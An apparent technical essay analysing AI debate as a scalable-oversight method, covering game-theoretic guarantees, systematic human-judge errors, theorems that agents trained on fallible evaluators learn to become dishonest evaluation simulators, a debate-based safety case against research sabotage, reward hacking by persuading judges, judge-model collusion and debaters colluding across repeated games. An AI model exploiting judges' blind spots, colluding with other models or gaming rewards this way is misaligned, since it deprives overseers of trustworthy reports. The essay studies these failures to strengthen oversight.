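One way to deal with cycling is to look at average play. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by repeating the single action that turned out best. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines when this is feasible if the actions are sentences. There are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 1,000 bits, so no algorithm can consider them all.

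They assume that a player can consult an oracle, a black box that returns the best reply to the opponent's play so far. Earlier researchers had shown that such an oracle isn't enough, because an efficient algorithm may still have regret of about √N, where N is the number of possible replies. If the oracle adds random noise to the record before choosing a reply, regret after T rounds is about √(T ln N). For 1,000-bit replies, ln N is 693, so with payoffs between 0 and 1, bringing average regret down to 0.05 takes about 277,000 rounds, times a constant. Chen and colleagues add an algorithm that also limits how much a player could have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time it was played.

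These convergence results hold, but they assume an oracle that can compute what a debater may be unable to compute. In the factoring debate, the oracle would have to return the interval that contains a factor. The guarantee also applies to the average of the strategies a player used during training. In matching pennies, that average can approach equal odds of heads and tails while the player is still switching between the two, so developers who keep only the final model get whichever strategy came last.

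Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5, a language model far behind the best of its time. The copies debated 100 reading-comprehension questions before a judge who couldn't see the passage. When the debaters sampled their words at random and saw slightly altered versions of the judge's scores, the judge chose the right answer more often than without noise (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the experiment compared three kinds of noise. It also doesn't test whether learning converges, because Chen and colleagues added noise only to debates between finished models and did no training.

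## When the judge is wrong: truth and verdict as separate variables

In doubly-efficient debate, the right answer to a question is whatever a given program returns when people answer its queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose this definition because they want contracts that people would judge to be correct. In their work on prover-estimator debate, they call human judgement a "ground-truth oracle", and Li and colleagues used the same set-up in October 2026. Under this definition, the theorems still hold when people reliably make a mistake, because the mistake becomes part of the right answer.

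A causal game can keep the two apart, with one node, Y, for the truth and another, E, for the human's evaluation.

### A sentence that everyone misreads

Suppose passage 617 of the 1,000-passage contract reads "No safety defect is too minor to ignore." Literally, this means that the supplier can ignore every defect, however minor, just as "No mountain is too high to climb" means that people can climb every mountain, however high. Most people misread it as requiring the supplier to deal with every defect. Suppose also that a court would enforce the literal meaning, that everyone the trainers ask misreads the sentence, and that the other 999 passages are fine.

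The program queries each passage, receives the answer "acceptable" 1,000 times, and returns "yes". "Yes" is therefore the right answer by definition, and Alice, who gives it, is the honest debater. Completeness guarantees that she wins against every opponent, even a Bob who understands the sentence perfectly. He can steer the debate to passage 617, but the verifier then queries a person, who says the passage is fine. Asking 20 million people would average out random mistakes, but this mistake is systematic and would remain.

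The Lipschitz condition doesn't help either, because it limits only the effect of small errors. Real people and a reader who never errs give opposite answers about passage 617, so the condition allows the program's output to change completely.

Irving describes debate as a way to speed up a huge computation that would otherwise explore every branch of the argument. Safety then depends on whether the full computation and all slightly altered versions of it are safe, and on whether debate training reaches one of these versions. Systematic human bias can make the first condition fail, regardless of the debate protocol. The contract is an example, because having real people check all 1,000 passages also gives the wrong answer.

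In a causal version, the text of a passage has arrows to Y (whether the passage is acceptable in court), to E (the reader's answer) and to Alice's label. Her reward is 1 if her label matches E and 0 otherwise, so Y has no arrow to the reward. Over all 1,000 passages, she earns an average of 0.999 if she always tells the truth and 1 if she always agrees with the readers. The difference is small, but every time passage 617 comes up, training favors the readers' answer over the true one.

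A modeller who adds Y to the graph still has to supply its values. When nobody knows the true answer to a question, we can use Y to work out what would happen if the judges were wrong, but not to find out whether they are.

Complexity-theoretic models can separate truth and verdict too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a fallible person questioning a single language model. Its guarantees depend on two error rates that the user must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

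### Asking a system what it believes

Friedl and colleagues use separate nodes for truth and evaluation in their work on training AI systems to report what they believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

A variable is observable at a decision if it has an information link to that decision, and latent if it doesn't. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who first inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in September 1846, which adds a link to the diagram. Developers can't base rewards directly on a variable that is latent for them, so the diagram has no arrow from that variable to the system's utility.

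Friedl and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty separately. Suppose the question is about Y and the system answers D.

- The answer is truthful if D is the actual value of Y.
- The answer is honest if D is the value of Y that the system considers most likely, given what it observes.

For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If the referee follows a mistaken report, the call is honest but not truthful, because the referee lacked information. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, and so overrules a correct report. That call is also honest but not truthful, this time because the referee had a false model of the world.

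If neither problem is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the value of Y is honest exactly when it is truthful. This is encouraging because developers can't see a system's beliefs, but they can reward true answers when they know the truth.

### What an agent learns from a fallible evaluator

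When the evaluator doesn't know the truth, the best it can do is reward answers that match its own best guess. The feedback rule is

U = 1 if D is the most likely value of Y given what the evaluator observes, and U = 0 otherwise.

An evaluation simulator is an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess. In the main example, an agent learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer evaluates its labels. To add some numbers, suppose that 50 of 1,000 training programs go wrong in leap years, and that the engineer always misses this fault and calls those programs correct. An honest agent that notices the fault earns 0.95 on average, while an evaluation simulator earns 1.

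Friedl and colleagues call such a mistake learnable, meaning that the agent's best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer instead mislabelled a random 5 per cent of programs, the agent couldn't predict which, and no policy would earn more than the 0.95 that an honest policy earns.

According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it follows an optimal policy under every distribution in question.

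Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators that make no mistakes in training. If the training programs contain no leap-year faults, an agent that aims to give the true label and an agent that aims to match the engineer give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only on programs with a fault the engineer would miss. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce either one. Dishonesty is therefore possible even if the evaluator is wrong only outside the training distributions.

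This second result shows what may happen but gives no probability. It also depends on Friedl and colleagues' definition of indifference, under which a training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The theorem would not apply to developers who could show that their training favours honest agents, or who could use a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might provide feedback on those internal workings.

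### Does a second debater change what the evaluator sees?

Friedl and colleagues do not analyse debate, so applying their theorems to it is an inference. The table compares the main conditions of the two theorems with what happens in a debate.

| Condition | Needed for | In a debate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes one decision and has one utility node | 5.1 | Fails, since debaters make several statements |
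| The agent's decision affects its utility only directly | 5.1 | Fails, since statements work by influencing the judge |
| No single policy is optimal under all probabilities | 5.1 | Usually holds |
| The evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training | 5.1 | Depends on whether Bob can correct them |
| The evaluator is right in training but wrong elsewhere | 5.2 | Depends on whether Bob can correct the judge everywhere |
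| Training is indifferent between robustly capable agents | 5.2 | Adding Bob doesn't change this by itself |

Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply directly because two of its conditions fail, but Alice still has an incentive to agree with a mistaken judge. The proof uses those conditions to show that a capable agent has learned how its environment works, and therefore knows that its answer is false. Without them, Alice might share the judge's mistake rather than knowingly give a false answer.

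Bob mainly adds a parent to the evaluator's node. In the code example, he could name a date in a leap year, and the engineer could run the program on that date and see it fail. Like Galle's telescope, this gives the observer information they lacked. If Bob can do this for every fault the engineer would otherwise miss, the learnable mistakes disappear.

To escape Theorem 5.2 in the same way, he would have to correct the judge on every distribution that might arise, including those that never came up in training.

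Unlike a telescope, Bob is trying to win. He has an equal incentive to find a date that makes a sound program look broken, so he adds reliable information only if the judge can tell a real fault from an apparent one. The feedback rule leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world and draws the right conclusions from what it sees. Under that assumption, an extra observation can't lower the evaluator's accuracy on average. Friedl and colleagues call the assumption overly optimistic and note that a fuller version would give the evaluator its own, possibly mistaken, model. We need that version for passage 617 because the readers can see every word and still reach the wrong answer.

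Bob learns from the same judge. If he explains the grammar of passage 617 and the judge still sides with Alice, training will teach him to stop making that objection. Both debaters will then be evaluation simulators, and when users later run the debate without human judges and accept Alice's output unless Bob objects, he will let this passage through.

### Fixed questions and shifting ones

In prover-estimator debate, the questions come from a fixed distribution μ, and the theorem guarantees correct answers on almost all questions drawn from it. Suppose 98 per cent of the questions in μ are about ordinary code and 2 per cent are about code written to hide its faults. If Alice is always right about the first kind and always wrong about the second, she is right 98 per cent of the time, which would satisfy a guarantee of 95 per cent. If half of the questions after training concern code with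 hidden faults, she is right only half the time. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only questions drawn from μ.

The theorem doesn't constrain Alice's answers to questions that μ never produces. We could change all of those answers without affecting anyone's expected payoff, so an equilibrium would remain an equilibrium. Theorem 5.2 similarly relies on the fact that training doesn't determine what an agent does in situations it never meets.

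The guarantee for doubly-efficient debate is stronger in this respect, because its honest strategies work for each question separately. The theorem still holds if the questions change, although debaters who learned the strategy only for the questions they practised on may fail on new ones.

The shifts Friedl and colleagues consider can also change how variables depend on one another. In one of their examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and then the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. The same could happen to an evaluator, for instance if the engineer began to rely on a faulty testing tool. In the debate theorems, this would mean replacing the oracle, which would also change the right answers.

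### Human judges in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the results. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the agent will stay about as honest after deployment, and its setting can tolerate some errors. "Honest" here means giving correct answers, which Friedl and colleagues would call truthful.

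The second claim involves human judgement. In its post about the sketch, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the name M for the full computation that Irving describes, with a judge at the end of every branch. Even if debate reached the same answers as M, the developers would still have to argue that those answers are true, which requires good judges.

In most debates, a model that imitates human judges would stand in for real ones. Its verdict could be wrong because people are wrong or because the model differs from them. If people are wrong about 2 per cent of a set of questions and the model differs from them on 1 per cent, the model is wrong about at most 3 per cent.

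The institute expects random errors to average out over training, so the safety case has to limit only systematic ones. Developers could measure human judges' errors by running trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. But judges who do well on mathematics may do worse where no one can check the answers, and they may have biases that nobody has thought to test. It also isn't clear how low the error rate needs to be. The model trained to imitate human judges might deliberately misrepresent their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The institute hopes to show that a judge model isn't capable of this, but isn't sure the argument would work for capable judges. It expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

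M could be wrong even if every human answer were right, because a debater could define one term differently in different subclaims. For instance, one judge might correctly accept that caffeine has a significant effect on test scores, meaning that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Another might correctly accept that a significant effect, meaning a large one, would justify giving caffeine to students. Neither judge sees both claims. Cross-examination can expose this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no rule against it.

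In the sketch, developers keep training the agent during deployment because the questions change. They continue to use debates to evaluate each answer and action, and regularly retrain the agent with the same reward. This is plausible only where a few bad actions can't do much damage, because some mistakes will happen before the next update. The agent therefore works in an offline datacentre that the developers reset after each run.

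Continued training keeps adding new situations to the training distribution, which narrows the gap that the latent-knowledge result in Theorem 5.2 relies on. But if the judge predictably gets the new questions wrong, continued training also creates the learnable mistakes described in Theorem 5.1 and teaches the agent to repeat them.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from 2025, proposes changing the debate protocol. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a rule that rejects up to a fraction ε of questions. If the debate reaches a rejected question, he replaces the human answer with any answer he likes. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of human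 errors of that size. Whether anything similar holds for debaters with limited computation remains open.

This would solve the problem with passage 617. Bob could get the passage declared unacceptable by rejecting every sentence with the same misleading construction, provided such sentences are rare enough. But he could do the same to a good passage in a flawless contract. Because the program requires all 1,000 passages to be acceptable, Alice loses if even one is rejected, so the protocol would probably never approve a contract. As in prover-estimator debate, the protection against error makes the protocol worse at handling arguments in which every step must hold.

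The choice of μ is a harder problem. Suppose people would get 10,000 of ten million everyday questions wrong, an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Trained debaters might bring only 1,000 questions to the judge, all from those 10,000. People would then be wrong every time, even though the assumption about everyday questions was true. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect something similar when AI agents do safety research: optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

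Bob's rule also has to cover any question that might come up, so it is too large to write down. The institute solves this by freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after he has seen the question under debate. The trainers ask Cliff whether to reject each question that comes up, and test him on samples from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff may need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

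One commenter on the post asked how experiments could establish ε when nobody has the true answers to compare with. Someone replied that researchers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions, or raise ε until the system stops being useful and then reduce it slightly. The second method would make the protocol as cautious as it can be while remaining useful, but that might not be cautious enough.

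The commenter also doubted that many arguments would survive. Suppose we replace the human oracle with one that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of its answers are relevant to one program, so Bob could overwrite all the relevant ones. Alice would then struggle to win unless she could prove the result without the oracle.

### Rhetoric and human judges

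Whether human errors are systematic enough to exploit is partly an empirical question. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit first impressions, add length, use logical fallacies, or use professional-sounding jargon. For each story, they made two versions of each style for each side, giving 68 debates including the four originals.

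Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit. Rewriting one side's arguments in a biasing style shifted verdicts towards that side, whichever side was right, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The 88 people who correctly identified which side used the biasing style chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else.

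This is good evidence that such errors exist, but it probably overstates the effect of an average attempt. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They told the debaters which style to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would produce the same behaviour. They also didn't test debates in which both sides used the tricks, where the effects might have cancelled out.

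Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. That means they sided with the first speaker 63 per cent of the time when that speaker was right and 59 per cent when it was wrong. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and with only four stories, an advantage from speaking first is hard to separate from the plausibility of particular suspects.

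Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found more encouraging results. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image biological molecules. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In the comparison group, people questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one statement, whether or not it was true, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

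The debate group started below 50 per cent, so judges who guessed again would also have improved, to about 50 per cent. Even so, the debate group finished nearly nine points above the other group. Measuring what people believed beforehand also guards against a problem in earlier studies. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses work that seemed to support simple oversight methods and finds that human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

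Groups of human judges did better still. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. UK AISI's list of research problems includes a related idea, weighting training signals by the raters' confidence. But a vote can't correct an error that all the judges share and feel sure about.

### Models as judges

The results for model judges may matter more, since trainers would use models for most of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13.1 per cent before the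 debate and 8.1 per cent after it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. In their version, a proposer solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They tested three pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on 120 visual puzzles, and compared debate with a version without a critic. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

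Debate raised the score by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains fell to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions, and a single critique worked as well as a longer exchange.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The judges also checked much less after the critic spoke, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The causal diagram has the same arrow from the critic's statement to the verdict for all five pairs. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

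None of these experiments trained the debaters to win. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported on models that were trained on a model judge's rewards, using mathematics problems with known answers. A single model trained this way learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem, much as Theorem 5.1 predicts when a judge makes learnable mistakes. Training with two debaters reduced this reward hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

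## Two small debates in which one guarantee holds and the other fails

A soundness theorem is about verdicts, while a missing path in a causal graph is about which variables a debater could gain by influencing. Two invented debates, both small enough to solve by hand, prove that neither kind of result implies the other.

### An illustration: one graph, two judges

Alice and Bob debate whether 91 is prime. Both know it isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91. Alice answers "prime" or "not prime" and states her confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent. After hearing her, Bob objects and states his own confidence. The judge knows the question, hears both debaters and picks a winner. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.

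If Alice says "prime", Bob can validly rebut her by naming the number's factors, but if she says "not prime", he can only make an invalid objection.

- The checking judge ignores confidence, sides with a valid rebuttal 90 per cent of the time, and falls for an invalid objection 10 per cent of the time.
- The impressionable judge always sides with the more confident speaker. If the two are equally confident, this judge goes by how the number looks. To this judge 91 looks prime, while 95 doesn't, because it ends in 5.

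These are Alice's chances of winning if she states full confidence and Bob replies as well as he can.

| Alice's answer | Checking judge | Impressionable judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Not prime" (true) | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Prime" (false) | 0.1 | 1 |

With the checking judge, Alice tells the truth in every Nash equilibrium, because Bob's best reply to "prime" would leave her with a payoff of only 0.1. Completeness and soundness both hold, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1. With the impressionable judge, Alice says "prime" with 100 per cent confidence in every Nash equilibrium, and wins. Bob can match her confidence but can't exceed it, and the judge breaks ties in favour of the answer that looks right. If she admitted even 1 per cent doubt, Bob could win by claiming more confidence.

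Both games have the ordinary debate diagram, with one statement from each debater, so the control test gives the same results for both, including a possible incentive to influence the verdict. That incentive is present in both games, since a different answer would have lowered Alice's payoff by 0.8 with one judge and by 1 with the other. So no test that uses only the graph can establish soundness.

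The full causal game does distinguish the two judges, because it also includes the function attached to the verdict.

A graph can sometimes show that soundness is impossible, though. Suppose the judge hears only Alice and doesn't know which number the debate is about, so neither the question nor Bob's statement has an arrow to the verdict. Alice can then defend 91 by saying whatever she would say to defend 97, which is prime, and she has the same chance of winning. So if completeness holds for 97, soundness fails for 91, whatever probabilities we choose.

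### An illustration: two true arguments

The second debate is about whether a caffeine study, paid for by a coffee company, has a clear flaw. It has two, an arithmetic error and the fact that the company chose which students took part. If Alice points out either one, she wins 90 per cent of the time, whatever Bob replies. If she denies that there is a flaw, Bob names one and she wins only 10 per cent of the time. Right and wrong answers about other studies win at the same rates, so the debate satisfies completeness and soundness.

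Let X be 1 if the judge ends up distrusting the company, and 0 otherwise. The last column below gives Alice's expected utility if she also cares about X with a weight of 0.1.

| Alice's statement | Chance of winning | Chance that X = 1 | Utility with weight 0.1 on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is an arithmetic error | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| The company chose the students | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| There is no flaw (false) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

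If Alice cares only about winning, X has no path to her utility, so she has no incentive to influence it and is indifferent between the two true arguments. If she also puts the small weight on X, she always chooses the argument that attacks the company. Her utility would drop from 0.97 to 0.92 if X took the value it would have had after the arithmetic argument, so she has an instrumental control incentive on X. The verdict is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases. Soundness therefore doesn't rule out an incentive to change the judge's mind about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate conveys.

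The gap between the two thresholds limits how much weight Alice can put on X before the verdicts become less accurate. She earns at least 0.9 for a right answer and at most 0.1 plus that weight for a wrong one. She therefore prefers a right answer as long as the weight is below 0.8, however strongly her statements affect X.

In other protocols, a smaller outside interest can be enough to void the guarantee. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time when the right answer is "yes". To influence X, she would give up at most as much of her chance of winning as the weight she puts on X, so the verdict is sure to be right more than half the time only if that weight is below 0.1. In prover-estimator debate, the reward guaranteed for honesty can be tiny, and the theorem can't rule out that Alice would give wrong answers for an outside interest worth more than that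 reward.

The lack of an incentive doesn't protect X either. If the argument about the company won 91 per cent of the time, an Alice who cared only about winning would always use it, and the judge would distrust the company 70 per cent of the time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects from their definition.

Alice might care about X because training left her with a goal other than winning, or because she expects to face the same judge again.

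### Do repeated debates change optimal play?

Irving and colleagues argued that remembering earlier debates does not change debaters' optimal play, because the games are zero-sum. They wrote that any equilibrium of the repeated game is "weakly dominated" by a strategy that treats each debate separately.

The main idea is standard, and *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) calls the zero-sum case "trivial". Suppose one debate is worth v to Alice under optimal play. She can get at least v per debate on average, whatever happened before, by playing her optimal strategy afresh each time. Bob can hold her to at most v in the same way, so ten debates are worth exactly 10v. With the checking judge, v is 0.9 and ten debates are worth 9.

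However, "weakly dominated" is too strong. It would mean that some strategy that plays each debate separately does at least as well against every opponent, but memory can help against weak opponents. Suppose Alice and Bob play two rounds of matching pennies, in which Alice wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Bob may also forfeit a round, which gives her 3. Alice tosses a fair coin in both rounds, except that if Bob forfeits the first, she shows heads in the second. This is still an equilibrium strategy, because she can lose at most 1 in the second round after gaining 3 in the first.

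She gets 4 against a Bob who forfeits and then shows heads, while tossing a coin whatever happened in the first round would average 3. She could also get 4 by always showing heads in the second round, but then she would lose that round to any Bob who shows tails. So no strategy that ignores the first round does as well against every Bob.

The sound part of the claim, that the value of each debate stays the same and separate play achieves it, needs five conditions:

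1. One debate does not affect the next.
2. Neither debater has private information that remains useful in later debates.
3. Each debater's total reward is the sum or average of its rewards from the separate debates.
4. Those rewards stay zero-sum.
5. Neither debater has vastly more memory than the other.

**A judge who remembers.** Suppose the judge of the caffeine debate next hears a debate about another study by the same company. Alice wins the second debate with probability 0.5, or 0.6 if the judge distrusts the company. Suppose also that the arithmetic argument now wins the first debate with probability 0.92, compared with 0.9 for attacking the company. If Alice treats the debates separately, she uses the arithmetic argument. The judge then distrusts the company with probability 0.2, so she expects 0.92 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.44 wins in total. If she attacks the company, the probability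 of distrust is 0.7, and she expects 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.47 wins. Both debates are zero-sum and Alice cares only about winning, but she now has an incentive to influence X.

A new judge for each debate would remove this incentive. Irving and colleagues state that each debate is an independent game, so their claim doesn't cover this case. This independence assumption would fail in practice if the same people judged many related debates, or if trainers updated a model judge on earlier debates.

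**Private information.** Suppose a judge has a blind spot for either statistics or law, with equal probability, and only Alice knows which. In each debate, Alice makes a misleading argument about either statistics or law. At the same time, Bob chooses which of the two kinds of argument to prepare to expose. Alice wins only if her argument falls in the judge's blind spot and Bob has prepared for the other kind. In a single debate she should aim for the blind spot, which wins half the time.

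Now suppose they hold 100 debates before this judge, and Bob doesn't learn the verdicts until the end. If Alice aims for the blind spot every time, Bob sees her first argument, prepares for that kind from then on, and never loses again, so her expected total is half a win. If she ignores what she knows and tosses a coin each time, she wins 25 debates on average.

*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) describes this trade-off, in which the informed player wants to use the information now without revealing it too quickly. The theory of these games grew out of work on disarmament negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

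Optimal play can be hard to find even in very small games of this kind. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, study a game whose hidden state has two possible values and stays the same from one round to the next with probability p. At p = ½ the state is drawn afresh each round, so playing each round separately is optimal. They prove that a particular strategy is optimal for p up to about 0.719 but not at a value near 0.733.

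*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) considers an informed player who faces two uninformed opponents. It finds that if the opponents can watch each other's games, the informed player's best strategy against one of them alone may no longer be best. Trainers would create the same situation if they let a pool of debaters see one another's transcripts.

Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind has a reason to gamble, because only winning matters, not the score. The same can happen across a series of debates if a debater's reward isn't the sum of her scores. Suppose the judge gives Alice a score between −1 and 1 in each debate, and the trainers keep her only if her total is positive. Before the last debate, her total is −0.5. A sound argument would earn 0.2, leaving her total negative. A wild claim would earn 0.8 with probability 0.3 and −0.8 otherwise. She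 makes the wild claim because only it could make her total positive, although it earns −0.32 on average.

Repetition matters much more when rewards aren't zero-sum and both debaters can gain together. Suppose each gets 3 if both overlook the other's lies and 1 if both expose them. If only one exposes the other, that debater gets 4 and the other gets 0. These are the payoffs in Sorin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single debate, both expose the lies. But if another debate always follows with probability at least 1/3, it is an equilibrium for each to overlook the other's lies until the other exposes one, and to expose every lie after that. A debater who exposed the other first would gain 1 now and lose 2 in every later debate.

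If both debaters know exactly how many debates there will be, this arrangement fails in the last debate, and therefore in each earlier one. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that limits on the players' memory can make cooperation possible even then. Zero-sum rewards prevent such an arrangement, but only while they remain in force. Irving and colleagues worry that a sufficiently strong Alice could hack the debate system so that both debaters win forever.

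**Unequal memory.** Neyman also studies repeated matching pennies between machines with limited numbers of internal states. A machine with n states eventually repeats itself, and a large enough opponent can learn the pattern and win every round from then on. This advantage disappears for large n if the opponent's size grows more slowly than exponentially in n, and becomes total if it grows at a faster exponential rate than 2ⁿ. For n = 20, 2ⁿ is already about a million, far beyond any difference in size between two copies of the same model.

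### What carries over from one language to the other

Once every node in a causal game has its function, an expected payoff means the same thing as in a debate theorem. A threshold such as 3/5 therefore carries over unchanged. So does the requirement that honesty succeed against every opponent, because the modeller can allow Bob any possible policy.

The two languages treat human judgement similarly but not identically. A debate theorem that holds for every oracle covers every function that might produce the human's answers, but it keeps the rest of the protocol fixed, including how the verifier turns those answers into a verdict. When the control test rules out an incentive, it does so whatever the function at each node. The impressionable judge is therefore not a counterexample to the debate theorems, because that judge doesn't follow the protocol. To express this difference, the modeller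 has to split the verdict node J into the human's answer and the verdict based on it. The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues allow fewer functions at the answer node, because they require either a robust computation or an oracle with a special algebraic form.

Modelling limits on computation requires a restricted set of policies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit Bob's computation only relative to Alice's, so the modeller has to specify what Alice can compute to define the limit on Bob.

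A graph does not determine the stability value ρ. For example, a claim that needs a majority of three subclaims has the same arrows as a claim that needs all three, but a different ρ.

| Result or condition | Does it translate? | What it becomes, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff thresholds | Exactly | A bound on expected utility, once every node has its function |
| Honesty succeeds against every opponent | Exactly | A statement about all of the opponent's policies |
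| For each Alice, a suitable Bob | After an addition | A mechanised graph in which Bob's policy responds to Alice's and she anticipates this |
| The theorem holds for any oracle | After an addition | A separate node for the human's answer, which may have any function while the rest of the protocol stays fixed |
| Human answers are independent | After an addition | One node per answer, with no arrows between them and no unmodelled common causes |
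| Limits on computation | After an addition | A restricted set of policies, at the cost of the graphical test that rules out value of information |
| Stability | After an addition | Nodes for the subclaims and a numerical bound on how errors spread |
| A missing path rules out an incentive on X | No | The debate theorems constrain verdicts and payoffs, and X is neither |
| Completeness and soundness | Not into a graph alone | The same graph fits a sound debate and an unsound one, although some missing paths make soundness impossible |
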